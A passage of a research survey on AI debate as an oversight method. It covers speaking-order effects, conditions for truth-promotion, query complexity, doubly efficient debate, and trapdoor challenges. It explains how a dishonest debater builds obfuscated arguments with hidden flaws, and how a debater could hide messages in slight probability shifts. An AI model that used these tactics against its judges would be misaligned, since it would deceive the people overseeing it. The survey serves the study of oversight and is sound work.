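Speaking order affected the results of the 2018 paper's own experiment, and sharing weights between debaters does not remove this effect. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that acted as judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With four pixels in total, the honest debater won 51.0 percent of debates when it went first and 68.4 percent when it went second. When the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, these figures rose to 83.8 and 86.7 percent. This rule helped the honest debater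 and nearly closed the gap between going first and going second. Both debaters used the same search algorithm and had full access to the judge, which made them equal and brought them fairly close to perfect play.

Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies for the effect of speaking order. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, though this might make the game noisier or harder to learn. They could hold two debates, reversing the order in the second, which doubles what the judge has to read. Or the judge could add a fixed bonus to one side's score, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points.

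All three remedies depend on who speaks first, which the judge can see. A similar bonus for the weaker debater would require the judge to know which debater is weaker, and by how much. Even if the debaters share weights, one may be weaker, because a model may argue better for some positions than for others. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior beliefs, and that sequential debate significantly favoured the second debater. Its questions had no known right answers, so the results do not show whether the effect of prior beliefs favours true answers.

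Irving and colleagues also propose giving each debater access to the other's internal activations. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". In the prime-counting debate, Bob would then know that Alice was lying about the total, but might still be unable to show the judge where the error was.

### When perfect players give the wrong answer

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked when optimal play leads to the truth. They call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium ends in a correct answer, which is the full standard from mechanism design. In their simplest model, the world is a list of features that both debaters know completely. Each debater announces an answer, then they take turns revealing true features until each has revealed $N$. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly,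 and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. With one more feature, it can fail completely. Suppose each debater has ten turns, and a claim is true only if eleven very improbable conditions all hold. All eleven do hold, but the claim's defender can establish only ten, and the judge will still think the eleventh very improbable. The opponent can therefore win just by talking about something else. Both debaters can foresee this, so their best strategy is to give the false answer from the start.

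This failure occurs because the truth is harder to argue for than the falsehood, even when the debaters have equal skill and information. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. They also describe debates in which each new feature reverses the judge's opinion, and debates in which a liar stalls by raising apparent problems that the honest debater must use turns to explain away.

These failures arise partly because debaters in the model can only reveal elementary facts. In the prime-counting debate, Alice commits to a total and then to a count for each half of the range, so Bob does not have to go through a million numbers. Kovařík and Carey consider commitments and high-level claims of this kind critical to the success of debate.

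The 2018 proposal also includes a warning sign that the judge can check. If reversing the speaking order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. But a small change doesn't show that the debate is truth-promoting. In the example with eleven conditions, the order makes no difference and both answers are wrong. The rewards would also change little if one debater were strong enough to win in either order.

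In the special case where the features are independent pieces of evidence, it matters more that the debaters are equal than that they are perfect. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, and each debater reveals its strongest pieces. The judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides leave out. If both leave out evidence worth a factor of four, the omissions cancel, but if only one side does, the judge's odds are wrong by a factor of four. The same is true of evidence that a debater overlooks. Kovařík and Carey left unequal debaters to future work and suggested modelling them as copies of one algorithm with different computing budgets. They expected stronger debaters to win even in situations that favour their opponents.

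### How little a judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to perfect debaters and ask how much the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting both the input and the transcript, to decide correctly. They prove that for an $n$-bit input, a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. If the answer depends on every input bit, the judge must inspect at least about $\log_2 n$ bits.

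The proof uses cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of $s$ logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her account or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits to check the gate's output against its two inputs. For a circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits.

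The result assumes "all-powerful provers", and the definition requires that the honest debater can always force the right verdict. If Bob is fallible, Alice can falsify one gate and compute all the others correctly from it, leaving a single fault among a million gates. If Bob accepts her values or points to a different gate, the judge rules for Alice. As in the prime-counting debate, Bob in effect gives the judge a 20-bit address, and one wrong bit directs the judge to a gate where Alice is right. Reading more gates would hardly help, since a random check of 1,000 would find the fault in only about one debate in a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading a logarithmic amount is still enough when the debaters' computing power is limited, the setting that doubly efficient debate introduced in 2023.

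## Obfuscated arguments: the 2020 experiments with human debaters

In the prime-counting debate, Bob misses Alice's lie because he is fallible, and more care would help him. Experiments at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 revealed a problem that more care does not solve. Sometimes both debaters knew that an argument was wrong but neither could find the mistake, and the rules then required the judge to accept it.

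The experiments used people in place of AI systems. In *Writeup*, a report on the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argued that if no set of rules gets human experts to give laypeople correct answers, training AI systems with superhuman expertise to do so will probably also be hard.

### Physics debates in front of lay judges

Two debaters who understood physics argued over problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little calculation. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. It wanted judges to pick the right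 answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered back to the strongest part of their case. The team therefore added a structure in which both debaters, in each round, support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other's claims. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A later rule deducts a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. The debater can recover the loss by leading the judge to a mistake in the opponent's argument, but only an honest debater has a mistake to find.

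The rules also allow cross-examination, to stop debaters from changing what they meant halfway through. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when it made a statement, before it knew where the debate would go. Barnes and colleagues rely on the debaters being copies of the same model, so that each knows what the other would answer. Human debaters can't be copied, so they were supposed to tell each other in advance what they meant, and to replay part of the debate if an answer came as a surprise.

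All of this helps an honest debater who knows where the flaw is, but it helps much less if the debater knows only that a flaw exists.

In August 2020, the team sought outsiders to try to beat the rules. Barnes, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, asked for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The two sides in the planned tests therefore differed by design, but the project did not report how they compared in skill. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had five minutes for the final round. They had to pass a screening test, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, the project's December 2020 report. The test required them to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong,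 which ensured that the debate problems would be hard for them.

### One person on both sides

An early case of the problem arose in a debate where Barnes played both debaters. The question was which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not identify the false step.

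These debaters had the same skill, information and time to think, and the false argument still went unrefuted. Barnes and colleagues did not want judges to decide by weighing two large arguments, even though a judge might have found the perpetual-motion argument more convincing and sided with the honest debater. They doubted that this would work in fields the judge does not understand. They wanted the debate to narrow to one small claim, and Barnes had no such claim to attack.

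Barnes and Christiano later reported that a dishonest debater can often construct arguments of this kind. As far as they could tell, this was possible for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, but no success rate. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the project had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. The team had come up with some such arguments, looked them over, and judged that people could get good at making them with practice. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often the problem would arise. It is much more certain that such arguments are possible, because there is a recipe for making them.

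### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement $F$. It picks some statement $A$ that neither debater can decide and that each thinks is about 50 percent likely, and it makes two claims:

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

Together the two claims imply $F$, so one of them must be false. If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, the first is false, but neither debater knows which claim is false.

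If the opponent challenges $A$, the dishonest debater picks another undecidable statement $B$ and claims $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. These two claims imply $A$. If $A$ is true, both are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on $B$. The debater can defend $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way. Each round doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and any particular one is almost certainly true.

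To make an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater only needs statements that both debaters find hard to decide. It doesn't need to be stronger than the honest debater or know anything the honest one does not. For physics debates, Barnes and Christiano suggest that the dishonest debater choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that assuming it would help the case. A debater who repeats this many times either ends up defending something true or collects many useful falsehoods that the opponent has let pass.

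A similar trick works in counting debates. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the total for a long range, can count exactly only within short intervals, and have to estimate the count for anything of intermediate length. Alice overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly each time she splits the range. Bob can't tell from his rough estimates which half has the larger error, so he guesses, and each guess excludes about half of the remaining errors from the debate. If the range consists of 1,024 short intervals and 8 of them have wrong counts, he reaches one of the 8 in fewer than 1 percent of debates.

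### The condition about the judge

Barnes and Christiano define the problem by comparing two situations that a judge would find hard to tell apart.

A judge can see much the same thing in two different situations: a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists that there is a mistake somewhere. In the first situation, the conclusion is false and both debaters know it. The argument for it is long and a few flawed steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can only say that every step has a small chance of being wrong. In the second, the conclusion is true and both debaters know it. The argument has no flaws, but it is so long that a few could invalidate it and nobody could find them by searching at random. The dishonest debater claims that such flaws exist but that it cannot locate them.

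This much would not yet defeat the judge. There is a further condition, which is easy to leave out: the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent should be expected to demonstrate a flaw if there were one. An honest debater who could do this would have a good reply to vague accusations. It would say that its opponent is well able to find mistakes in an argument like this one and has not found any. The judge would then know that the detection probability for this argument is high, and could treat the missing flaw as evidence that the argument is sound. The honest debater may be unable to give this reply for three reasons:

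- The claim about the opponent is false. The opponent would probably not find a flaw even if there were one.
- The honest debater does not know whether the claim is true.
- The honest debater knows that it is true but cannot convey this to the judge through debate, for example because the knowledge is an intuition from seeing many examples.

If the claim is false, the judge is right not to believe it, and only a more capable opponent would help. If the honest debater does not know the detection probability, nobody else may know it either, and someone would have to measure it, perhaps by planting flaws in similar arguments. If the honest debater knows it but cannot explain why, the judge still cannot use the result, even though both debaters are good enough. Making them stronger or more evenly matched would not change that, because the problem is that the judge does not know what they can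 do.

Barnes described such an intuition to Filan. In a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument fishy because it uses forces when energy arguments are generally simpler, but in a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A debater develops this kind of intuition by working through many problems. To justify it, the debater could claim that energy arguments worked well on the first half of those problems and on the second half, and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater is likely to remember how every problem went, so they would again be arguing about a long list that neither can check.

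Looking for suspicious features does not solve this problem either. Obfuscated arguments are long and do not follow the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but the same can be true of honest arguments. An expert who uses a shortcut must either justify it to the judge or spell out the whole argument without it. When Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, each already contained around 30 questions.

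### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows without revealing its factors that the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it.

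The example works best if both debaters consider only candidates up to the square root of RSA-2048, a limit that Barnes and Christiano do not mention. Exactly one of the two primes lies in that range, so exactly one of the dishonest debater's claims is false. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but not which one. If it could always tell, it could narrow down the range until it had factored the number. If it guesses instead, it needs about 1,000 correct guesses in a row to find the factor, and the chance of that is less than 1 in $10^{300}$.

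The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong but that it can't tell which. Every step of the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest argument, so a judge who checks a step of each would have to be extraordinarily lucky to notice the difference.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The failure to find a mistake is a reason to trust the proof, whereas the failure to find a factor gives the judge almost no information. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof would not be very long.

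So the example is useful because it satisfies every condition for an obfuscated argument except the one about the judge. The same two debaters, with the same abilities, fail to find a flaw in both cases, but their failure is strong evidence that there is no flaw in only one of them. To recognize this difference, the judge has to know how hard each search is for debaters of that ability. Barnes and Christiano expect this difficulty to be much harder to judge in practice, and they note that some incorrect proofs passed as correct for years.

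### Why equality is not enough

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed, a randomly chosen step is sound 99.9 percent of the time. An honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is has to check 950 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Under the structured rules, ten rounds of halving reduce 1,000 steps to about one, but a debater who guesses in each round ends up at the flawed step about once in 1,000 debates, which is no better than picking a step at random.

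If a debater can check $m$ of the 1,000 steps, its probability of detecting the flaw is $m/1000$, regardless of the opponent's strength. When two debaters can each check 10 steps, the flaw goes undetected in 99 percent of debates, compared with 5 percent when each can check 950. A judge who knows only that the debaters are equal cannot tell these cases apart. If one debater can check 950 steps and the other all 1,000, they are unequal, but the judge can rely on either to find the flaw.

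The chance of catching a flaw depends as much on the length of the argument as on the debaters. The pair who can check 950 steps would catch a single flaw in a 100,000-step argument less than 1 percent of the time. A dishonest debater can choose how long to make its argument, so a good record on short arguments is weak evidence that a flaw in a long one would be caught.

The number of flaws needed to make the conclusion false also matters. The figures below are for a 1,000-step argument in which a debater checks steps at random.

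| Flawed steps, if the conclusion is false | Steps to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 100 | 29 |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would have found a flaw. This is true if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either sort of argument.

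A fallible judge makes the problem worse. In the 1,000-step argument, the honest debater accurately estimates that each step is 99.9 percent likely to be sound, while the dishonest debater says 100 percent. A judge who wrongly sees a flaw in 1 percent of sound steps would find about ten imaginary flaws for the single real one. The project used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, which gives debaters the right incentive in principle but still requires a judge who can distinguish probabilities this close. In Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single sub-question to favour the honest side, a requirement they call probably unreasonable.

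### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Cross-examination extended the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems in which a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. The result still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano had not expected real models to have. They had hoped a model could use its own concepts to navigate an argument far too long to write out, and show the judge only the parts that mattered.

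They came to regard this as overly optimistic. They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that Arthur may make random choices and accepts a small chance of error. The judge can therefore trust only arguments that the debaters have the computing power to verify. But if there is enough computing power to check every step, Barnes and Christiano point out, the debate is unnecessary, because both debaters can write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them.

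This still allows arguments that are too long for an unaided person, but it leaves out much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90 percent confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. An expert's argument is short because it uses sophisticated concepts. Without them, it may become so long that the expert could no longer find an error in it, or could find one but not convince the judge that it is an error. This last obstacle comes from what the judge knows about the debaters, whereas the limit to MA follows from their computing power.

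### Objections and replies

Readers of *Debate update* proposed several solutions to obfuscated arguments. One suggested that each debater write a detailed argument in advance, in language the judge can understand, and that the opponent quote passages from it and ask for support. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only if the argument is short enough to write down. That again limits debate to the complexity class MA.

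Another reader thought the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step but probably would not succeed, because the honest debater's reasons may be only that one approach feels messy and another feels cleaner. The problem also remains, according to the same reply, if the other expert finds the argument suspicious but cannot explain why to the judge. The second debate therefore runs into the same condition about the judge. Someone also asked why the judge could not verify all of the honest debater's steps in the RSA-2048 example. For a short proof the judge presumably could, which is another reason why the example is weaker than the physics ones.

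*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restated the problem formally. Alice breaks a question into many subquestions and answers them all. Exactly one answer is wrong, but neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob then has to check every answer, so debate loses the efficiency of following a single path through the argument.

The post also considers letting Bob test Alice. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she claims there are none, he can name them. This would give the judge some of the missing information about what the debaters can do. A reader objected that Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against her only if the test problem were known to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody yet knew how to state such a similarity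 assumption usefully.

Another comment on the post suggested that obfuscated arguments may only be possible in circumstances a judge can recognise, because the liar has to spread the chance of error over many steps without contradicting itself. The reply was that weak versions are common. If the question is which option is best, for example, Alice can offer the best one she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases Bob wins if he has more resources, so one could give extra resources to each debater in turn and see whether the answer changes. This deliberate inequality between the debaters helps the judge in such cases, but it would not help with RSA-2048, where a debater with twice the computing power still finds nothing.

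In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments as something debate needs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to provide one.

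## Doubly efficient debate: a minimum competence in place of equality, 2023–2024

Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that if debaters can check every step of an argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker could do so without any debate. But the model may imitate people badly, and nobody would find out without asking people about every step. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed how a debate can require people to judge only one step of an argument, however long it is, while the debaters write out and check the whole argument. They called this debate "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

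### Checking one step of a long argument

One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Some steps are mechanical, but others, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear, require human judgement. The formal model represents these judgements as questions to the oracle.

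Suppose that carrying out the plan takes $T$ steps, and that debater $A$ claims the outcome is "yes". If every question to the oracle has one fixed answer, the debate goes as follows:

1. $A$ writes out a transcript of all $T$ steps, including its predictions of what people would answer.
2. $B$ names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. $A$ wins if the step is right, and $B$ wins if it is wrong.

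If the correct outcome is "yes", an honest $A$ can carry out the plan once and copy down the results, so $B$ has no error to point to. If it is "no", any transcript that ends in "yes" contains a wrong step, and $B$ can find it by carrying out the plan itself. The honest debater therefore always wins. Its running time is $O(T \log T)$ (at most a fixed multiple of $T \log T$), only slightly more than the plan itself takes. The number of questions put to people does not depend on $T$.

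The protocol relies on cross-examination, which here includes both questioning separate copies of a debater and letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript. Removing the earlier messages from a language model's context is enough to get a fresh copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination. It works by repeated halving, like the prime-counting debate, except that $A$ states what the computation's memory contains at each halfway point. A computation of a million steps takes only 20 rounds, but the judge has to read a full copy of the memory in each round.

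Classical theorems show that a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover. These theorems do not hold in general when the computation queries an oracle, so this protocol needs a second debater, and the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues need extra assumptions.

### When people give different answers

People may disagree about whether a study's flaws are clear, so the paper's main theorem treats each human answer as a random draw, as if the judge picked a person at random and asked. A claim now counts as true if the computation outputs "yes" more than two-thirds of the time, and as false if it does so less than one-third of the time. The debaters go through the computation in order, and at each step:

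1. $A$ states the probability that the answer is "yes", given the transcript so far.
2. The debaters draw an answer with that probability. Each gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than the probability $A$ stated, $A$ records a "yes". Neither side can bias the draw as long as the other side's copy really picks at random.
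3. $B$ may stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to $r$ randomly chosen people. $B$ wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from the stated probability by at least a set tolerance, and otherwise $A$ wins.

If $B$ never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript decides it. In the caffeine review, $A$ might say that 75 percent of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If $B$ objects, the raters' answers show whether the true figure is close enough to 75 percent. If $B$ objects to a mechanical step, the judge carries out that step without asking the raters.

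Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be "$K$-Lipschitz", meaning that if no probability of a human answer changes by more than $\delta$, the probability that the computation outputs "yes" changes by less than $K\delta$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing an average with a parity. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no" to a question, and the computation asks one of them at random and outputs the answer. If each person's chance of saying "yes" rises from 0 to 0.1 percent, so does the computation's chance of outputting "yes", and $K$ is about 1. If the computation instead asks everyone and outputs "yes" when an odd number of them say "yes", the same change raises its chance of outputting "yes" from 0 to 43 percent.

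Under this condition, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 if $A$ is honest, and a false one wins with probability at most 2/5 if $B$ is honest. Taking the majority verdict of about 65 independent debates would make the result 95 percent reliable. The number of people the judge has to ask depends on $K$ but not on the length of the computation. The proof sets $d = 150K$, rounded up, and uses a tolerance of $1/(4d)$. For $K=1$ the tolerance is 1/600, and

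$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100 = 192 \times 150^2 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

Carrying out the computation once with real people would take at most $T$ questions and give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time, so with these constants a debate saves human effort only if the computation contains more than about 20 million judgements. Much of this number comes from generous margins in the proof. Setting $d = 20$ in the same inequalities reduces it to about 354,000 questions and changes the bounds from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.59 and 0.44.

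Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check the proof, and they advise readers to trust the constants in the checked version where they differ from the paper's. The check covers the protocol's correctness and counts only queries to the oracle as running time, according to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which documents it. The check makes a mistake in the derivation unlikely, but real debaters may still fail to satisfy the proof's assumptions.

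### How strong each side has to be

The definition of a guarantee limits only the honest debater's running time, so the guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater is a million times faster. With fixed answers, this is because no amount of computing can produce an error-free transcript that ends in the wrong outcome, and $B$ can find an error in about $T$ steps however hard $A$ worked to hide it.

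The 2023 definition therefore sets a weaker requirement than equal ability, which Irving and colleagues asked for in 2018 and Chen and colleagues still list as an assumption of debate.

The definition does restrict the dishonest debater in other ways. Its copies cannot communicate, and it cannot influence the oracle, so people answer a disputed question the same way whatever the debaters have said about it. The guarantee therefore covers an opponent that computes more than the honest debater, but not one that is better at misleading the people who answer.

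The minimum competence still required of each debater is the ability to carry out or check the whole computation. This takes a lot of work when answers are random, because in the proof the honest debater estimates every probability from $192\,d^2 \ln(100T)$ simulated answers. For $K=1$ and a computation of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million per step and 50 billion in total.

Each debater must also be able to predict human judgement accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

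Some questions ask whether a solution exists, for example whether there is a workable plan for answering the caffeine question. $A$ then proposes a plan, and the debate is about whether it works. The theorems for this case count only the time to check the plan, not the time to find it. An honest $A$ therefore needs to be able to find a good plan, an ability that an honest $B$ doesn't need. If $A$ doesn't find one, that is only weak evidence to the judge that none exists, unless $A$ is known to be good at finding them.

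The guarantee does not fully constrain debaters who meet the minimum. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse an $A$ that shifts all its stated probabilities slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the verdict. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, it could choose its evidence to hint that neglected maintenance is to blame. Shifts smaller than $1/(16d)$, which is 1/2,400 for $K=1$, barely affect who wins, but over enough steps they can reveal a substantial part of the hidden message. Holland and colleagues propose letting $B$ challenge the average error over many steps, which catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check.

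### When a debater falls below the minimum

The theorems make no promise about a debater that falls short, and the judge may not notice that one has. With fixed answers, there are four cases to compare:

| Claim | Debaters | What the judge sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Both meet the minimum | No valid objection | Right |
| False | $B$ falls short | No valid objection | Wrong |
| False | Both meet the minimum | A wrong step, which $B$ points out | Right |
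| True | $A$ falls short | A wrong step, which $B$ points out | Wrong |

The first two cases look alike to the judge, and so do the last two. A wrong step proves that $A$'s transcript is faulty, but a better transcript might have supported the same conclusion.

Suppose $A$ is defending a true claim and the plan involves 1,000 human judgements. If $A$ predicts each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, only 37 percent of its transcripts will be free of errors. A $B$ that can find any error will win the other 63 percent of debates, even when the error does not affect the outcome. A less capable $B$ would miss some of these errors, so $A$ would win more often. The debaters' relative strength therefore matters only when the honest debater falls short of the minimum competence.

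Using two copies of the same model does not solve this. If $B$ mispredicts the same human answers as $A$, it will not dispute $A$'s predictions, and the judge will never ask people about them. This protects $A$ when it defends a true claim, but it also leads the judge to accept a false claim that rests on an error both copies make.

When answers are random, a weak $B$ can also lose by objecting to correct steps. In the proof, $B$ stops the debate when its own estimate differs from $A$'s stated probability by at least $1/(2d)$, or 1/300 for $K=1$. Suppose the claim is false but $A$ states every probability correctly. If $B$ does nothing, the computation will most likely end in "no" and $B$ will win. But if $B$ can simulate only 10,000 answers per step instead of 50 million, its estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of 0.005. That is larger than 1/300, so $B$ objects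 to about half of all such steps and will almost certainly stop the debate within ten of them. The judge then asks 19.9 million people, finds that $A$ was right about the disputed step, and rules in favour of the false claim.

$B$ would do better if it accounted for its own error and stopped the debate only when the difference exceeds 0.025, which is five standard errors. False alarms would then be very rare, but $A$ could make errors of about 0.025 per step without $B$ stopping the debate. For $K=1$, such errors can change the probability of a final "yes" by only about 0.025, so $B$ would still usually win. For $K=20$, they could change it by as much as 0.5, which is enough to reverse the verdict. Whether $B$ is competent enough therefore depends on the computation as well as on $B$, and the judge would have to know something about both.

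A judge who is unsure whether the debaters meet the minimum competence cannot apply the theorem's error bound directly. If she is 90 percent confident that $B$ meets it, she can conclude only that a false claim has at most a 10 percent chance of winning, even though the theorem's bound for fixed answers is zero.

In one respect, a minimum competence is easier to verify than equality, because the judge can test each debater alone on computations that people have already checked step by step. But those computations will be fairly short, unlike the ones she needs the debate for.

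Training may also fail to bring debaters up to the minimum. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) notes that the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that a debater can find it. In its model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and have to learn this from verdicts on a series of questions. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, $k$ wrong verdicts force the debaters to make a large multiple of $k$ mistakes. These cases were chosen to show what can go wrong, so they are not evidence of how often it would. They do show that a theorem like the 2023 one is not by itself evidence that trained debaters are competent.

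### The price: a complete argument that people could check

The 2023 theorems apply only if someone could write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers how restrictive that is. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine (a simple formal model of a computer) can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, a human-checkable version of an AI system's reasoning always exists and is at most polynomially longer. But that can still be far too long. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while the full justification for the rule is about as long as the data itself. An honest debater would have to write out or check that justification, so even a model that reliably gives the right answer would fall short of the minimum competence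 the theorems require.

The post therefore adds a second oracle to the model, which represents what the debaters know and people do not. This oracle can answer "I don't know", and each of its other answers can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 smaller ones. The full version would have a million steps. $A$ could instead write only the short version and then expand one step that $B$ picks, which would take 2,000 steps in total. $B$ would then pick one of the smaller steps for the judge to check.

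Obfuscated arguments defeat this shortcut. $A$ can claim to know the answers to all 1,000 subquestions even when the second oracle answers "I don't know" to each. $B$ may then need the full million steps to find a single wrong answer, while $A$ uses only about 2,000 steps, so the honest debater, $B$, may need hundreds of times as much computing power as the dishonest one.

### Challenging a debater with related subproblems

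As a remedy, the post proposes testing, within the debate, whether $A$ can solve the kind of subproblem it claims to have solved. This generalises the factoring test, in which a fresh copy of $A$ has to answer questions about a product of primes that $B$ chose. $B$ makes up a problem similar to those in $A$'s transcript, together with a hidden solution called a trapdoor. If the copy does not give the right answer, $B$ may continue the debate on the planted problem, where it can use the hidden solution to prove its case. Otherwise, $B$ has to choose a step from $A$'s transcript as before.

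The test works only if $B$ can produce such problems with their solutions and $A$ cannot tell them from the real ones. If $A$ could recognise the planted problems, it could answer them honestly and bluff about the rest.

The post shows that even the first requirement can fail. A cryptographic hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose a subproblem supplies a random string and asks for a second string that makes the function produce a certain fixed output. $B$ cannot plant a solution, because finding even one pair of strings that works is too hard. If the required output is part of the problem and can vary, $B$ can easily plant a solution by choosing both strings, applying the function, and using the result as the required output. The two problems look almost the same, so it may not be obvious in advance whether a given kind of subproblem allows the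 test.

Assuming that each condition and its opposite come up equally often would guarantee that $B$ can plant solutions, but the post rejects this assumption as unreasonable. $B$ could write down a problem and a random candidate solution, and reverse the condition if the candidate failed it. But reversing a condition can make an easy problem intractable. For example, finding a path of at most a given length between two points on a network is easy, but finding a longer one that visits no point twice is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. Under the assumption, even honest debaters would have to solve problems that are beyond them.

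The post contains no theorem about the modified protocol, which still lacks a usable assumption about how close the planted and real problems are in difficulty. It leaves open which problems the protocol can handle, and includes a request for natural examples of problems that break down into hard subproblems without trapdoors.

The test is also one-sided. It can expose an $A$ that claims abilities it lacks, but only if $B$ thinks to make the challenge and can construct a suitable problem. If $B$ never makes the challenge, the test cannot help a judge who worries that $B$ is silent because it is weak.

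## Experiments with stronger and weaker debaters, 2023–2026

An experimenter who sets questions with known answers can tell whether a silent debater has missed something, which a judge cannot do. Several teams have run debates on such questions since 2023, and most of these teams compare "stronger" and "weaker" participants. Those words can refer to three different gaps between participants.

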